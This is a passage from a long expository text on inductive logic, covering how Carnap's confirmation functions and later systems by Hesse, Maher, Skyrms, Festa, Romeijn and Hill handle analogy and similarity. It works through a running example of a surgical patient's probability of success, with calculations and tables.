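|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Over sixty | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
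| Over sixty, high blood pressure | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The first row shows that one patient's success raises the probability of another's even when nobody knows whether the patients are alike. Hesse makes the same comparison to isolate the effect of resemblance. Here a shared age group adds about 0.04 to the 0.56, and shared blood pressure adds another 0.07.

Logicians had long felt that one should weigh the properties two cases share, not merely count them. Carnap could do this using width. A shared property that covers fewer Q-predicates is stronger and raises the probability more. The logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had asked whether analogy always increases confirmation, but could not prove from her axioms that it does. This didn't surprise Carnap, since the increase depends on widths, which earlier theories of probability had neglected.

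The increase from a single case is usually small, and Carnap thought it should be. Several matching cases raise the probability much more. If s₁ reference cases have M1, and s₂ of those also have M2, the probability is (s₂ + w₂)/(s₁ + w₁). Each success adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, while each failure adds one to the denominator only. Ten successes among women over sixty with high blood pressure would give Mary a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92.

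The same reasoning works for other values of λ. With eight Q-predicates, a reference patient who shares both of Mary's known properties raises her probability of success to 0.83 if λ is 2, but only to 0.52 if λ is 80. The figures for c* also depend on the chosen language. Adding smoking to the vocabulary would lower the value of 0.67 from c* to 0.60, even if nobody had recorded who smoked.

### Patients who are known to differ

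In the records described at the start, five earlier patients were women over sixty with high blood pressure, and three of them had successful operations. In a language that also includes a predicate for sex, what is known about Mary is consistent with two Q-predicates, one with a successful operation and one without. Her probability of success on c* is therefore (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 57 per cent.

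The other 195 patients have no effect on this figure. The operation succeeded for 177 of them (91 per cent), but each differs from Mary in sex, age or blood pressure. c* thus uses the narrowest reference class that the language can describe and moves its frequency somewhat towards 1/2. If the records of the five patients who match Mary had been lost, her probability would be exactly 1/2, despite the 177 successes.

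In the language of eight Q-predicates, Mary will be either a Q1 or a Q2. Suppose the only earlier patient was a Q3, who was over sixty and had a successful outcome but had normal blood pressure. The extra share goes to Q3, which Mary cannot be. Q1 and Q2 keep one share each, so her probability of success is 1/2.

Choosing a different λ would not help, because Hesse's theorem covers every confirmation function that satisfies the conditions Carnap had laid down by 1952. One of these conditions is that exchanging any two Q-predicates leaves the probabilities unchanged. Exchanging Q1 with Q2 turns "Mary will be a Q1" into "Mary will be a Q2" but does not alter the record of a Q3, so the two hypotheses must be equally probable given that record.

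Some loss of support is reasonable. Suppose the earlier patient's file shows that she was over sixty and had a successful outcome, but omits her blood pressure. Mary's probability of success is then 0.60. If the physician finds the missing reading, the probability rises to 0.67 if it was high and falls to 0.50 if it was normal. Weighted by their probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, the two results average 0.60, as they should. It is much harder to accept that a single difference cancels every similarity. In a language with nineteen properties besides the outcome, a patient who matches Mary in eighteen of them would count for no more than one who matches her in none.

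This matters because a careful physician can always find a known difference between the patient and the reference cases. Carnap required people to use all the evidence they have, but Hesse points out that every probability would then return to its initial value. A physician who leaves out blood pressure to get a more useful answer can't call that answer an approximation, because including blood pressure would remove all influence of the reference cases rather than refine the answer.

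Suppose a hundred operations succeed on patients who differ from Mary in being younger, having normal blood pressure, or both. Keynes would count this variety as good evidence that the operation succeeds for all patients, including her, but on c* her probability of success stays at 1/2. A hundred successes among patients who match her in both recorded properties would raise it to 101/102, although Keynes thought such near-repetitions the least valuable evidence.

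### Achinstein's criticism

Achinstein (1963), in *Variety and Analogy in Confirmation Theory*, proved that no confirmation function satisfying Carnap's requirements could take account of either variety or analogy. His example, which Hesse reports, concerns whether the metal rhodium has some new property, such as conducting electricity. The prediction that rhodium conducts should get the most support from evidence that platinum, a very similar metal, conducts. It should get less from evidence that a quite dissimilar substance, such as oxygen, conducts, and the least from evidence that a dissimilar substance does not.

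Achinstein considered the hypothesis that if rhodium has its known properties, then it conducts. All three pieces of evidence confirm this equally. For example, suppose the language describes only conductivity and two other properties, and that rhodium has both of the others, platinum has one and oxygen has neither. The hypothesis is false only if rhodium falls under one particular Q-predicate out of eight, so on c* it starts with a probability of 7/8. Any reference case with a different Q-predicate raises this to 8/9, whether it is platinum that conducts or oxygen that doesn't.

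That small increase does not support the prediction, because a conditional of this kind also counts as true if rhodium lacks one of its known properties, which nobody supposes. Hesse therefore asked how probable it is that rhodium conducts, given the properties it is known to have. That probability is 1/2 on each of the three pieces of evidence, the same as with no evidence at all.

Achinstein also argued that Carnap could not save his account by appealing to width. The analogy theorem gives more weight to stronger shared properties, but it assumes that the reference case has every property the target is known to have. Platinum lacks one of rhodium's known properties, so the theorem doesn't apply.

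Carnap imagined three physicists who each heat a hundred pieces of metal to test whether all metals expand. One uses only iron, another uses iron and copper, and the third uses six different metals. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had doubted that any numerical measure could do justice to such differences in variety, and Carnap answered that c* did. Yet his formula for the probability of a law, given a sample without exceptions, contains only the size of the sample, the size of the universe, the number of Q-predicates and a width. It has no term for how much the specimens differ, so all three physicists would get the same value.

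Carnap's reply, *Variety, analogy, and periodicity in inductive logic*, appeared in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. Achinstein's objection about analogy holds for the functions Carnap had published up to 1952, as the calculations for Mary and for rhodium confirm. But Carnap had already announced new axioms, partly for other reasons, and Hesse showed that they allow a function on which platinum counts for more than oxygen. The new axioms no longer require all Q-predicates to be interchangeable, only the attributes within a family and families of the same size. One may still exchange success with failure, but only for every patient at once. This turns the record of a Q3 into the record of a Q4, so the proof that Mary's probability must be 1/2 no longer works.

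## Carnap's later systems, with distances between attributes

Carnap tried two ways of giving resemblance more influence. In 1959 he and the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller published a system for languages with several families of attributes. It deals with individuals who share some properties and differ in others, like Mary and a patient of her age with normal blood pressure. His last work, *A Basic System of Inductive Logic*, published in two parts after his death, in 1971 and 1980, deals with attributes that resemble each other, like orange and red. Both systems use the letter η, but with different meanings.

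### Mixing two rules

Suppose a language records only whether a patient's blood pressure is normal or high, and whether the operation succeeds or fails. Carnap and Stegmüller considered two ways of extending the λ-continuum to these two families. The joint rule treats the four Q-predicates as if they were the attributes of one family, as c* does, which allows for a connection between blood pressure and outcome. The separate rule assumes there is no connection, so it calculates one probability for the blood pressures alone and another for the outcomes alone, then multiplies them.

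Carnap tested both rules on small examples, which Hesse simplifies to three possible arrangements of four individuals. In the table, every prior weight α is 1, and the probabilities are in thousandths.

| Four patients | Separate rule | Joint rule | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with each Q-predicate | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Two with normal pressure and success, two with high pressure and failure | 1.11 | 4.76 | 2.94 |
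| Two with normal pressure and success, two with normal pressure and failure | 6.67 | 4.76 | 5.71 |

Carnap wanted the probabilities to increase from the top row to the bottom. Two pairs of identical patients are more uniform than four different ones, and the pairs are more alike if all four patients have normal blood pressure. The separate rule gives the first two arrangements the same probability, because in both of them two patients have normal pressure and two operations succeed. The joint rule gives the last two the same probability, because both consist of two identical pairs. Carnap therefore combined the rules:

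m = η × m(separate) + (1 − η) × m(joint)

The weight η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 1/2, the mixture puts all three arrangements in the right order.

Now suppose the only reference case is a patient with normal blood pressure whose operation succeeded, and Mary has high blood pressure. On the separate rule, the probability that the first patient has normal pressure and Mary has high pressure is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The probability that both operations succeed is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability that the first succeeds and Mary's fails is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The whole description therefore has probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 if Mary's operation succeeds and 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 if it fails. On the joint rule, the first patient's Q-predicate has probability 1/4, and the probability that Mary then has any given different Q-predicate is 1/5, so the description has probability 1/20 whether her operation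 succeeds or fails.

With equal weights, success gets (1/18 + 1/20)/2, which is 19/360, and failure gets (1/36 + 1/20)/2, which is 14/360. Mary's probability of success is therefore 19/33, or about 0.58. The joint rule alone would give 0.5, as c* did in the previous section, and the separate rule alone would give 0.67. The mixture falls slightly below the midpoint because two patients with different blood pressures are a little less probable on the separate rule than on the joint one, which lowers the separate rule's weight from 1/2 to 5/11.

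### Hesse's argument for the mixture

Hesse set three conditions for a theory of analogy. First, a reference case that shares some of the target's properties, differs in others and has a further property should raise the probability that the target has the further property too, at least when the similarities carry enough weight. Second, this support should grow as the similarities gain weight relative to the differences. Third, a reference case with the further property should give more support than an otherwise identical case without it.

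She checked these conditions for three families, using the simplest extension of Carnap's formula, in which the families are either all separate or all joint. The language now includes age again, and Mary is over sixty with high blood pressure. The table gives Mary's probability of success after one earlier patient, still with equal weights and every α equal to 1.

| Earlier patient | Joint rule | Separate rule | Equal mixture |
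|---|---|---|---|
| Over sixty, high pressure, success | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Over sixty, normal pressure, success | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Under sixty, normal pressure, success | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Under sixty, normal pressure, failure | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The mixture satisfies all three conditions. It also gives the right order in Achinstein's example, where rhodium's probability of conducting electricity is 0.58 if platinum conducts, 0.56 if oxygen does and 0.44 if oxygen doesn't. The separate rule gives the same probability however closely the reference case resembles the target, and resemblance affects the mixture only through the weights. The two rules keep equal weight when the earlier patient differs from Mary in one known property, but when the patient differs in both known properties, the separate rule's weight falls to 1/3 and the probability moves towards 0.50.

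Carnap had added an "axiom of analogy" to the new system, but Hesse showed that it doesn't guarantee this ordering, since the separate rule satisfies the axiom by itself. Some further axiom has to exclude η = 1.

Hesse thought that Carnap's introduction of the mixture looked arbitrary, and she tried to derive it from something more basic. In her view the basic inference should be one between cases that are known to differ, not between identical balls drawn from a bag. She divides the evidence about Mary into two parts. If the physician knew only that the earlier operation had succeeded, Carnap's old system with λ = 4 would give Mary a probability of 0.6. If the physician knew only that the two patients' blood pressures differed, it would give 0.5. With both pieces of information, the difference should weaken the support from the earlier success without cancelling it. The probability should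 therefore lie between the two values, and η determines where:

η × 0.6 + (1 − η) × 0.5

Hesse also assumes that predictions about one property from that property alone are the same as in the old system. Carnap's mixture for two families then follows. With η = 1/2 the result is 0.55, slightly below 19/33. The results differ because Hesse uses the same λ in both rules, whereas setting every α to 1 makes λ equal to 2 for each family and 4 for the Q-predicates.

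Her derivation gives a reason to use the mixture, which Carnap's three examples did not. It doesn't give a value for η, and it covers only what one reference case implies about one target. Many exchangeable functions assign the same probabilities for every pair of patients but different probabilities once a third is included.

### Learning whether a difference matters

In 2000 Maher gave axioms for a mixture of this kind that apply to any number of cases. Huttegger explains the system with a theorem of de Finetti's. If an infinite series of observations is exchangeable, one can treat it as random draws from a population whose make-up is unknown, with a prior probability for each possible make-up. For blood pressure and outcome, the make-up consists of four shares, one for each Q-predicate. The two properties are independent in the population if the share of patients with both normal pressure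 and success equals the share with normal pressure multiplied by the share with success. For example, if half the patients have normal pressure and 80 per cent of operations succeed, independence requires that 40 per cent of patients have both.

Carnap's usual rule spreads the prior probability smoothly over all possible make-ups. Exact independence then has probability zero, just as a surface inside a solid has no volume, and no evidence could raise that probability. Keynes's generalisations had the same problem when p₀ was 0. Maher instead gives independence a positive probability. Carnap's rule then applies to each family separately if independence holds, and to the Q-predicates otherwise.

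The physician can then learn from the records whether blood pressure matters. Suppose the operation succeeded for 18 of 20 patients with normal pressure, and the records also include five patients who, like Mary, have high pressure. The next table compares two possible results for those five, with equal starting weights and every α equal to 1.

| Successes among the five with high pressure | Joint rule | Separate rule | Equal mixture | Final weight of independence |
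|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

If four of the five operations succeeded, the two groups look much the same, and including the patients with normal pressure raises Mary's probability from 0.71 to 0.80. If only one succeeded, the records are strong evidence that blood pressure matters, and the patients with normal pressure have almost no influence. The narrowest reference class would exclude these twenty patients in both situations, and the broadest would include them in both. With the mixture, the physician doesn't have to decide in advance whether to use them. This partly answers Hesse's worry about judgements of causal irrelevance, because the irrelevance of blood pressure becomes a hypothesis that the records can support or undermine, although the physician still needs a prior probability for it.

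### Does independence explain similarity?

Huttegger doubts that independence is the way to achieve Maher's aim of treating Q-predicates that share an attribute as similar. If normal pressure with success is similar to high pressure with success, then populations made up mostly of these two kinds of patient should have considerable prior probability. The same goes for the other three pairs of Q-predicates that share an attribute. A population consisting only of one such pair satisfies independence, so assigning probability to independence may put probability on the right populations. Huttegger objects that doing so is neither necessary nor sufficient for capturing these similarities.

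To see that it isn't sufficient, suppose we assign all the probability for independence to a single population in which each Q-predicate has a share of exactly one quarter. Since the shares are already known, we can't learn anything from draws. Mixing this hypothesis with the joint rule gives Mary a probability of 0.5 after one success with normal pressure, so the analogy disappears.

It is not necessary either. Four versions of Carnap's rule, one for each similar pair, can assign a prior weight of 2 to each member of the pair and 1 to each of the other two Q-predicates. An equal mixture of the four gives Mary a probability of 9/17, or about 0.53, although independence has probability zero in each version. Later systems also use mixtures like this for a single family.

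Maher could accept the objection and still keep the mixture, since it handles the 25 patients well. But the mixture seems to be a theory of relevance rather than resemblance. In the example that gave 19/33, the earlier patient and Mary have no known property in common. The earlier success raises the probability of success for Mary only because blood pressure may be irrelevant to success. Hesse also noted the lack of a known common property in the inference she took as basic.

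The mixture also has problems with more than two properties. Carnap mentioned that he was working on an extension with the mathematician John Kemeny. Maher examined both their model and Hesse's in *Probabilities for multiple properties* (2001), and Huttegger notes that Maher found problems in extending his own system. One defect of Hesse's version is that it treats the families as either all independent or all potentially connected. In Mary's case, her probability is 0.58 after one success by a patient over sixty with normal pressure. Suppose the physician then finds ten more files that don't record the outcome, five for patients over sixty with high pressure and five for patients under sixty with normal pressure. These files are good evidence that blood pressure rises with age, but they contain nothing about the operation. Yet they count so heavily against the separate rule that Mary's probability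 falls to 0.504.

An obvious fix is to let some families be connected and others independent, but each way of grouping the families then needs a prior weight. This is manageable for three families, which can be grouped in five ways, but ten families can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

### Attribute spaces

Under the mixture, attributes within a family remain interchangeable apart from their prior weights, so the four orange balls still cannot support red more than blue. In the Basic System, Carnap gave the attributes a geometry. He represented an ordinary attribute like red as a region of an attribute space, whose points are the most specific properties of one kind, such as exact shades of colour.

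Maher uses a cube whose three axes measure the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each from 0 to 1. Pure red is the corner (1, 0, 0), and the attribute red is a region around that corner. Carnap first used such a space to set the prior probability of each attribute, written γ, equal to its width, the proportion of the space it occupies. (In his earlier system, width was a number of Q-predicates.) If red fills a twentieth of the cube, its γ is 1/20. Predictions then follow the previous section's rule for unequal prior weights, with λγᵢ now the weight of attribute i.

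With λ = 2, the probability of red starts at 0.05 and rises to about 0.37 after one red ball. Carnap tried various values of λ on a range of examples and concluded that λ should be 1 or 2. Maher argues for 2, because with that value the predictions for an attribute that fills half its space agree with Laplace's rule.

Widths remove some of the dependence on vocabulary. Under the 1952 rule, dividing blue into light blue and dark blue would lower the prior probability of red from 1/4 to 1/5, just because the list of colours was longer. In the Basic System, red keeps the same region and the same γ. Carnap also required all the basic attributes in a family to be of one kind. This excludes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue", because it combines colour with time. Things examined before a certain date are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue.

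But widths only give attributes unequal prior weights, so they cannot make observed orange balls count in favour of red as long as Johnson's sufficientness postulate (Carnap's λ-condition) holds.

### From distance to influence

Carnap meant to use the distances between attributes to let an observation of orange favour red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Basic System has three kinds of parameter: λ, the widths γ, and an η for each pair of attributes, which measures how similar they are. The closer two attributes lie, the more an observation of one should support a prediction of the other.

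A painter's colour wheel, with red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet in that order, can illustrate this. Suppose an urn contains only red, orange, green and blue balls, each colour with a prior probability of 1/4. Under the old rule with λ = 4, drawing one orange ball raises the probability of orange to 0.4 and lowers each of the others to 0.2. A rule that used distance could keep orange at 0.4 but divide the remaining 0.6 unequally, with illustrative values of 0.3 for red, which is one step from orange, 0.2 for green, two steps away, and 0.1 for blue, three steps away.

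| Next ball | Steps from orange | Old rule | With distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Red | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Green | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The draw has made red more probable and blue less probable. Exchangeability also holds, since orange followed by red and red followed by orange both have probability 1/4 × 0.3.

They don't yet amount to an inductive method, because they determine only the probabilities after a single ball. After an orange ball and a green one, many different probabilities for red would be consistent with the table. The λ-condition had settled such questions by making it irrelevant which other colours had been drawn, and a system without it needs another principle. Carnap's systems also required predictions to converge to the observed frequencies as observations accumulated, so distance could matter only while evidence was limited.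 Some later writers reject this restriction.

Carnap was still working on the problem near the end of his life, and a draft section from 1969, *The Analogy Influence*, survives among his papers in Pittsburgh. He suggested a weaker version of the λ-condition that might allow similar attributes to affect each other, but he didn't find out which probability functions satisfy it. Di Maio derived the whole family of these functions 25 years after Carnap's death, in *Predictive Probability and Analogy by Similarity in Inductive Logic* (1995). Johnson had obtained the same kind of result from his stronger postulate. People who accept the weaker condition can work out which predictions it allows, but they still have to decide how similar attributes such as orange and red are.

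Maher also notes that Carnap never extended his methods to relations between individuals, continuous quantities or cases with rich background knowledge. Mary's physician faces at least two of these, since blood pressure is continuous and the physician knows a great deal of medicine. Maher regards this as a limit on what Carnap completed rather than on his approach, and points out that Bayesian statisticians have built probability models for many realistic problems.

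### Conceptual spaces

Cognitive scientists later developed a theory much like Carnap's. In Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, as in Carnap's attribute spaces, properties are regions and nearby points are similar. Sznajder (2016), in *Inductive Reasoning with Conceptual Spaces*, interprets Carnap's late work in terms of conceptual spaces. Gärdenfors distinguishes a symbolic level of representation from a conceptual one, and on Sznajder's reading Carnap's older inductive logic was entirely symbolic. It could represent "orange" and "red" as different predicates but could not represent the colours as close, until the attribute spaces added the conceptual level.

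Douven, Verheyen and colleagues, including Gärdenfors, agree in *Analogical reasoning* (2025) that Carnap had in mind conceptual spaces or something close to them. They think he left his spaces underdeveloped, and they use the later theory of conceptual spaces to take up his approach to analogy. They also say his late work abandoned a long attempt to define inductive reasoning by the form of sentences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes less of a break, because even in 1950 Carnap had usually stated his requirements in terms of meaning, apart from the definition of c*. Both descriptions can be right about the colours, since a requirement can concern meanings without including a measure of how close they are.

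Sznajder also disputes the common view that Carnap was becoming a subjectivist. The geometry gives this objection some support. If the distance between orange and red is part of what the colour words mean, it belongs to the language people adopt before they look at any balls and isn't an opinion about the urn.

But more than one geometry may be reasonable. On the painter's wheel, blue is two steps from red and green is three, so a red ball would favour blue over green. In Maher's cube, pure blue and pure green are equally far from pure red, so a red ball would favour neither. Maher thinks any natural representation will give acceptable widths, and that one should change the representation if it doesn't. To apply that advice to distances, people would already have to know whether blue or green should gain more from a red ball.

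## Adding similarity while keeping order irrelevant

Dropping Johnson's sufficientness postulate, the obstacle in the case of the orange balls, does not require giving up exchangeability. Several philosophers have looked for rules in which similarity affects the probabilities but the order of the observations does not. They rely on de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable series, by which choosing an exchangeable rule amounts to choosing a prior.

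### De Finetti's representation theorem

Suppose a coin has a known chance p of landing heads. Any given series of n tosses with h heads then has probability p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), whatever the order. Someone who doesn't know p can average this figure over the possible values of p, and the result still ignores order. De Finetti proved the converse: every exchangeable probability for an infinite series of tosses is an average of this kind. In symbols,

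P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n − h) dμ(p)

where the prior μ spreads a total weight of 1 over the values of p between 0 and 1. Only one μ fits any given exchangeable probability. For an urn with k colours, p becomes a list of chances p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1, and nᵢ is the number of balls of colour i:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ p₁^n₁ × … × pₖ^nₖ dμ(p)

Carnap's rule comes from one type of prior, the Dirichlet distribution. Its density is proportional to

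p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

and the average value of pᵢ under it is αᵢ divided by the sum of the α's. Observing n₁ balls of the first colour, n₂ of the second and so on multiplies the density by p₁^n₁ × … × pₖ^nₖ. The product is another Dirichlet distribution, with αᵢ + nᵢ in place of αᵢ. The probability that the next ball has colour i is therefore (nᵢ + αᵢ) divided by n plus the sum of the α's, which is Carnap's rule with unequal prior weights. If every α is 1, the density is flat, so a person who uses c* treats all compositions of the urn as equally probable.

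Zabell (1991) notes that exchangeable series are appropriate only when people know all the possible types of outcome in advance. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz doubts something more basic, De Finetti's suggestion that a chance is an objectified degree of belief. Schwarz thinks this assumes a symmetry that rational degrees of belief shouldn't have. The theorem itself doesn't depend on what chances are, and it applies to anyone who judges that order is irrelevant.

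### Mixing Carnapian rules

In 1993 Skyrms proposed averaging several of Carnap's rules that differ in their prior weights. An average of exchangeable probabilities is also exchangeable. In de Finetti's terms, the new prior is a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, and it need not be a Dirichlet distribution.

For the urn with red, orange, green and blue balls, a "warm" rule has prior weights of 3 for red, 3 for orange, 1 for green and 1 for blue. A "cool" rule has weights of 1, 1, 3 and 3. If each rule starts with probability 1/2, each colour has an initial probability of 1/4, the average of 3/8 and 1/8.

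Now somebody draws an orange ball. The warm rule had given orange a probability of 3/8 and the cool rule 1/8, so by Bayes's theorem the ratio of their weights changes from 1:1 to 3:1. Each rule also counts the orange ball in the usual way.

| | Warm rule | Cool rule | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the rule after the draw | 3/4 | 1/4 | |
| Next ball red | 3/9 | 1/9 | 0.278 |
| Next ball orange | 4/9 | 2/9 | 0.389 |
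| Next ball green | 1/9 | 3/9 | 0.167 |
| Next ball blue | 1/9 | 3/9 | 0.167 |

The probability of red rises from 0.25 to 3/4 × 3/9 + 1/4 × 1/9 = 0.278, and that of blue falls to 0.167. Within each rule, the orange ball makes red less probable, from 3/8 to 3/9 and from 1/8 to 1/9. The increase comes entirely from the shift towards the warm rule. If the ball had been blue, the probability of red would have fallen to 0.167, although either way the sample contains one ball and no reds. This difference violates the sufficientness postulate.

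After four orange balls, the warm rule has 15/16 of the weight. Red then has a probability of 0.24 and blue 0.09, whereas Carnap's rule with λ = 4 gives each 0.125. As more balls are drawn, their counts outweigh the prior weights and red's advantage over blue shrinks.

After an orange ball, the mixture gives green and blue the same probability because it has only two groups of colours. Skyrms's own example makes finer distinctions. His wheel of fortune can stop at north, east, south or west, and he mixes four equally weighted rules, one for each direction in which the wheel might be biased. *Reasoning by Analogy in Inductive Logic* (Hill, 2013) reports figures for this example that correspond to prior weights of 5 for the favoured direction, 2 for each of its neighbours and 1 for the opposite direction. After one north, the probability of another north is 0.40, compared with 0.22 each for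 east and west and 0.16 for south.

### Festa's counterexample and his replacement

A good result after one spin doesn't guarantee good results after many. Carnap had stated a general principle of analogy. Suppose attribute i is more similar to j than to k. Then, for any record e of other observations,

c(next is i, given e and a j) ≥ c(next is i, given e and a k)

The philosopher Roberto Festa proved that Skyrms's method violates this principle. Suppose the wheel has stopped five times at south and five times at west. East is next to north and south is opposite it, so if the wheel stops next at east, that should support north at least as well as a stop at south would. But Skyrms's method gives north a probability of 0.065 after a stop at east and 0.068 after a stop at south.

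This happens because the ten earlier spins have left only two serious candidates, the rule biased towards south and the rule biased towards west. East is next to south but opposite west, so a stop at east doubles the weight of the south rule relative to the west rule. The south rule gives its lowest probability to north. Another stop at south also favours the south rule, but only by a factor of 10/7.

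Hill thinks no rational person would accept this. But the calculation is a correct use of Bayes's theorem, given Skyrms's four hypotheses. The weakness may be that none of these hypotheses includes a bias towards the south-west, even though the ten spins suggest one.

Theo Kuipers, another philosopher, proposed a different test, which he called virtual analogy. Replacing an observed j with an i lowers the probability that the next outcome is j. Replacing an observed k with an i likewise lowers the probability of k. If i is closer to j than to k, the first drop should be smaller:

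c(j, given e and a j) − c(j, given e and an i) < c(k, given e and a k) − c(k, given e and an i)

Skyrms's method can fail this test too. Let e be a hundred norths and a hundred souths, and let i be east, j north and k west. The drop is 0.00493 for north and only 0.00478 for west. The violation is tiny, but the principle is meant to hold for every record.

Festa kept Skyrms's idea and asked which mixtures satisfy Carnap's principle without exception. He considered three attributes, two of them similar to each other and equally unlike the third, as with red, orange and blue. His mixtures may contain any number of Carnapian rules, provided the rules can be ordered so that the prior weight of red never decreases, nor does that of orange, and the prior weight of blue never increases. At least two of the rules must differ in the weights they give both red and orange, and at least two must differ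 in the weights they give both red and blue.

The warm and cool rules meet these conditions, with the cool rule first in the order. Whatever the earlier draws were, an orange ball shifts weight towards the warm rule and a blue ball shifts it towards the cool one. Since the warm rule always gives red a higher probability than the cool rule does, orange always supports red better than blue does.

Festa recognised that his solution could not be extended to the wheel. East is next to north, so its weight would have to rise along the line of rules as north's weight rises and south's falls. But east is also next to south, so its weight would also have to rise as south's rises and north's falls, and no line of rules can meet both conditions.

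Di Maio's functions, derived from Carnap's weaker postulate, are another exchangeable option. Under this postulate, if the total number of red and orange balls and the rest of the record stay fixed, each replacement of an orange ball with a red one must change the probability of red by the same amount. Hill finds this requirement somewhat arbitrary and notes that the resulting analogies seem to hold only under conditions on the earlier evidence and on several parameters. Huttegger noted in 2016 that nobody knew whether Skyrms's mixtures, like Carnap's rule, follow from postulates about observations, so it is hard to tell what a person who uses them has assumed.

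### Similarity in two steps

In 2006 the philosopher Jan-Willem Romeijn built an explicit similarity relation into the prediction. His example uses two properties, sex and marital status, which divide people into husbands, bachelors, wives and unmarried women. He assigns each pair of groups a degree of relevance, which must be symmetrical but need not behave like a distance. He makes bachelors more relevant to husbands than wives are.

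One Carnapian rule first predicts the next person's sex. Two others then predict marital status, one from the records of men and one from the records of women. The degrees of relevance determine the parameters of all three rules. For illustration, let λ be 2 for sex and 8 for marital status, with equal prior weights in each rule.

| Only person observed so far | Next is a man | If a man, he is married | Next is a husband |
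|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 2/3 | 5/9 | 0.37 |
| Bachelor | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0.30 |
| Wife | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| Unmarried woman | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.17 |

Observing a bachelor makes a husband more probable than observing a wife does. With these parameters, this is true however many people have been observed. It requires only that λ for marital status, which is 8, be greater than the prior weight of men in the first rule, which is 1. If the two numbers were equal, the two steps would reduce to a single Carnapian rule, and observing a bachelor or a wife would have the same effect on the probability of a husband.

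The table also shows a drawback of working in steps. A wife shares a property with a husband and an unmarried woman shares none, but observing either one gives the same support to the prediction of a husband, because the records of women don't affect predictions about the marital status of men. Romeijn argued that the underlying statistical model could be generalised to other similarity relations.

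Hill objects that the model treats the two properties differently, since starting with marital status instead of sex would give different predictions. The objection is serious if "male" and "married" are uninterpreted symbols. It is much weaker if we have reasons to think sex matters more to the question, but then those reasons, rather than the model, determine which cases are similar.

### What a strict analogy principle permits

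Pure inductive logic, which the mathematician Jeff Paris and his colleagues developed at Manchester, deals only with uninterpreted symbols. Its practitioners state a principle and try to find every probability function that satisfies it, rather than proposing a function and testing it on examples.

Hill and Paris measured the difference between two Q-predicates by the number of properties on which they disagree, known as the Hamming distance. Their analogy principle has the same form as Carnap's. If Q-predicate i is closer to j than to k, an observed j must support i at least as well as an observed k. But their principle covers more kinds of evidence, including reports such as "either this record or that one is correct". They also require exchangeability and two further symmetries. Swapping two properties throughout, or a property with its negation, must leave all probabilities unchanged.

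With two properties, the four Q-predicates form a square, like Skyrms's wheel. Hill gives a complete list of the functions that satisfy the principle in this case. Each is very restrictive because, in de Finetti's terms, its prior puts all its weight on at most eight possible compositions of the population.

For example, suppose a physician is certain that one blood pressure level, normal or high, accounts for 80 per cent of patients, and that one outcome, success or failure, accounts for 80 per cent of operations, but doesn't know which level or which outcome. The physician is also certain that the two properties are independent. There are then four possible populations, which the physician considers equally probable. After the physician observes one patient, the next is most likely to match in both properties (0.46), less likely to differ only in blood pressure or only in outcome (0.22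 each), and least likely to differ in both (0.10), as the principle requires.

Even if a thousand patients all have normal pressure and a successful operation, the probability that the next will be like them never exceeds 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). This violates Reichenbach's axiom, which requires predictive probabilities to converge to the observed relative frequencies whenever those frequencies have a limit.

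The assumption of independence gives a worse result for Mary, who has high blood pressure. Suppose the operation has failed for all ten patients with high pressure and succeeded for all ten with normal pressure. Her probability of success is still 1/2, because the physician has ruled out any connection between pressure and outcome. Every function on Hill's list that gives these twenty records a positive probability also gives Mary 1/2, because every function on the list makes the two properties independent in every population it allows. Maher's mixture avoids this result by giving some weight to the possibility that the two are connected.

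The principle conflicts with learning about connections between properties, because such learning sometimes requires treating the less similar case as better evidence. Suppose the physician suspects that the operation suits patients with one level of blood pressure and harms those with the other, but doesn't know which. A failure with normal pressure is then good evidence that the operation suits patients with high pressure. It supports the prediction "high pressure and success", although it differs from that description in both properties. A failure with high pressure differs in only one property but counts against the prediction.

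With three or more properties, the only functions that satisfy the principle either rule out learning from experience or allow at most two Q-predicates in the population, and those two can differ in only one property. A function of the second kind would make it impossible for the records to include both a woman over sixty with high pressure and a younger one with normal pressure. If the principle requires closer cases to give strictly more support, no function satisfies it.

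The result may be due to the proof's unusual evidence, which consists of reports of the form "either this record or that one". Hill replies that such evidence can arise, for instance when two experts disagree, but also examines a weaker principle that considers only complete records. The separate rule, which predicts each property from its own counts, satisfies this weaker principle for two properties but not for three. Suppose λ is 2 for each property and the operation has failed for two women over sixty with high pressure. If it fails for a third such woman, the probability that the next patient will be over sixty, have high pressure and come through well is 0.128. If it instead succeeds for a younger woman with normal pressure, the probability is 0.144, although this success differs from that description in two properties and the third failure differs in only one. It is hard to call this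 a mistake, because a third failure adds little to two, whereas the first success shows that the operation can work.

Hill therefore tried a more modest principle, which ranks two cases only when one shares with the target everything that the other does and more, as in Keynes's example of book bindings. For any number of properties, some probability functions satisfy this principle strictly. With three properties, however, the only such functions assume that all three are independent and that at least two are exactly as common as their opposites. A physician who used one of these functions could still never learn that blood pressure affects the outcome.

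### Support from similar structure

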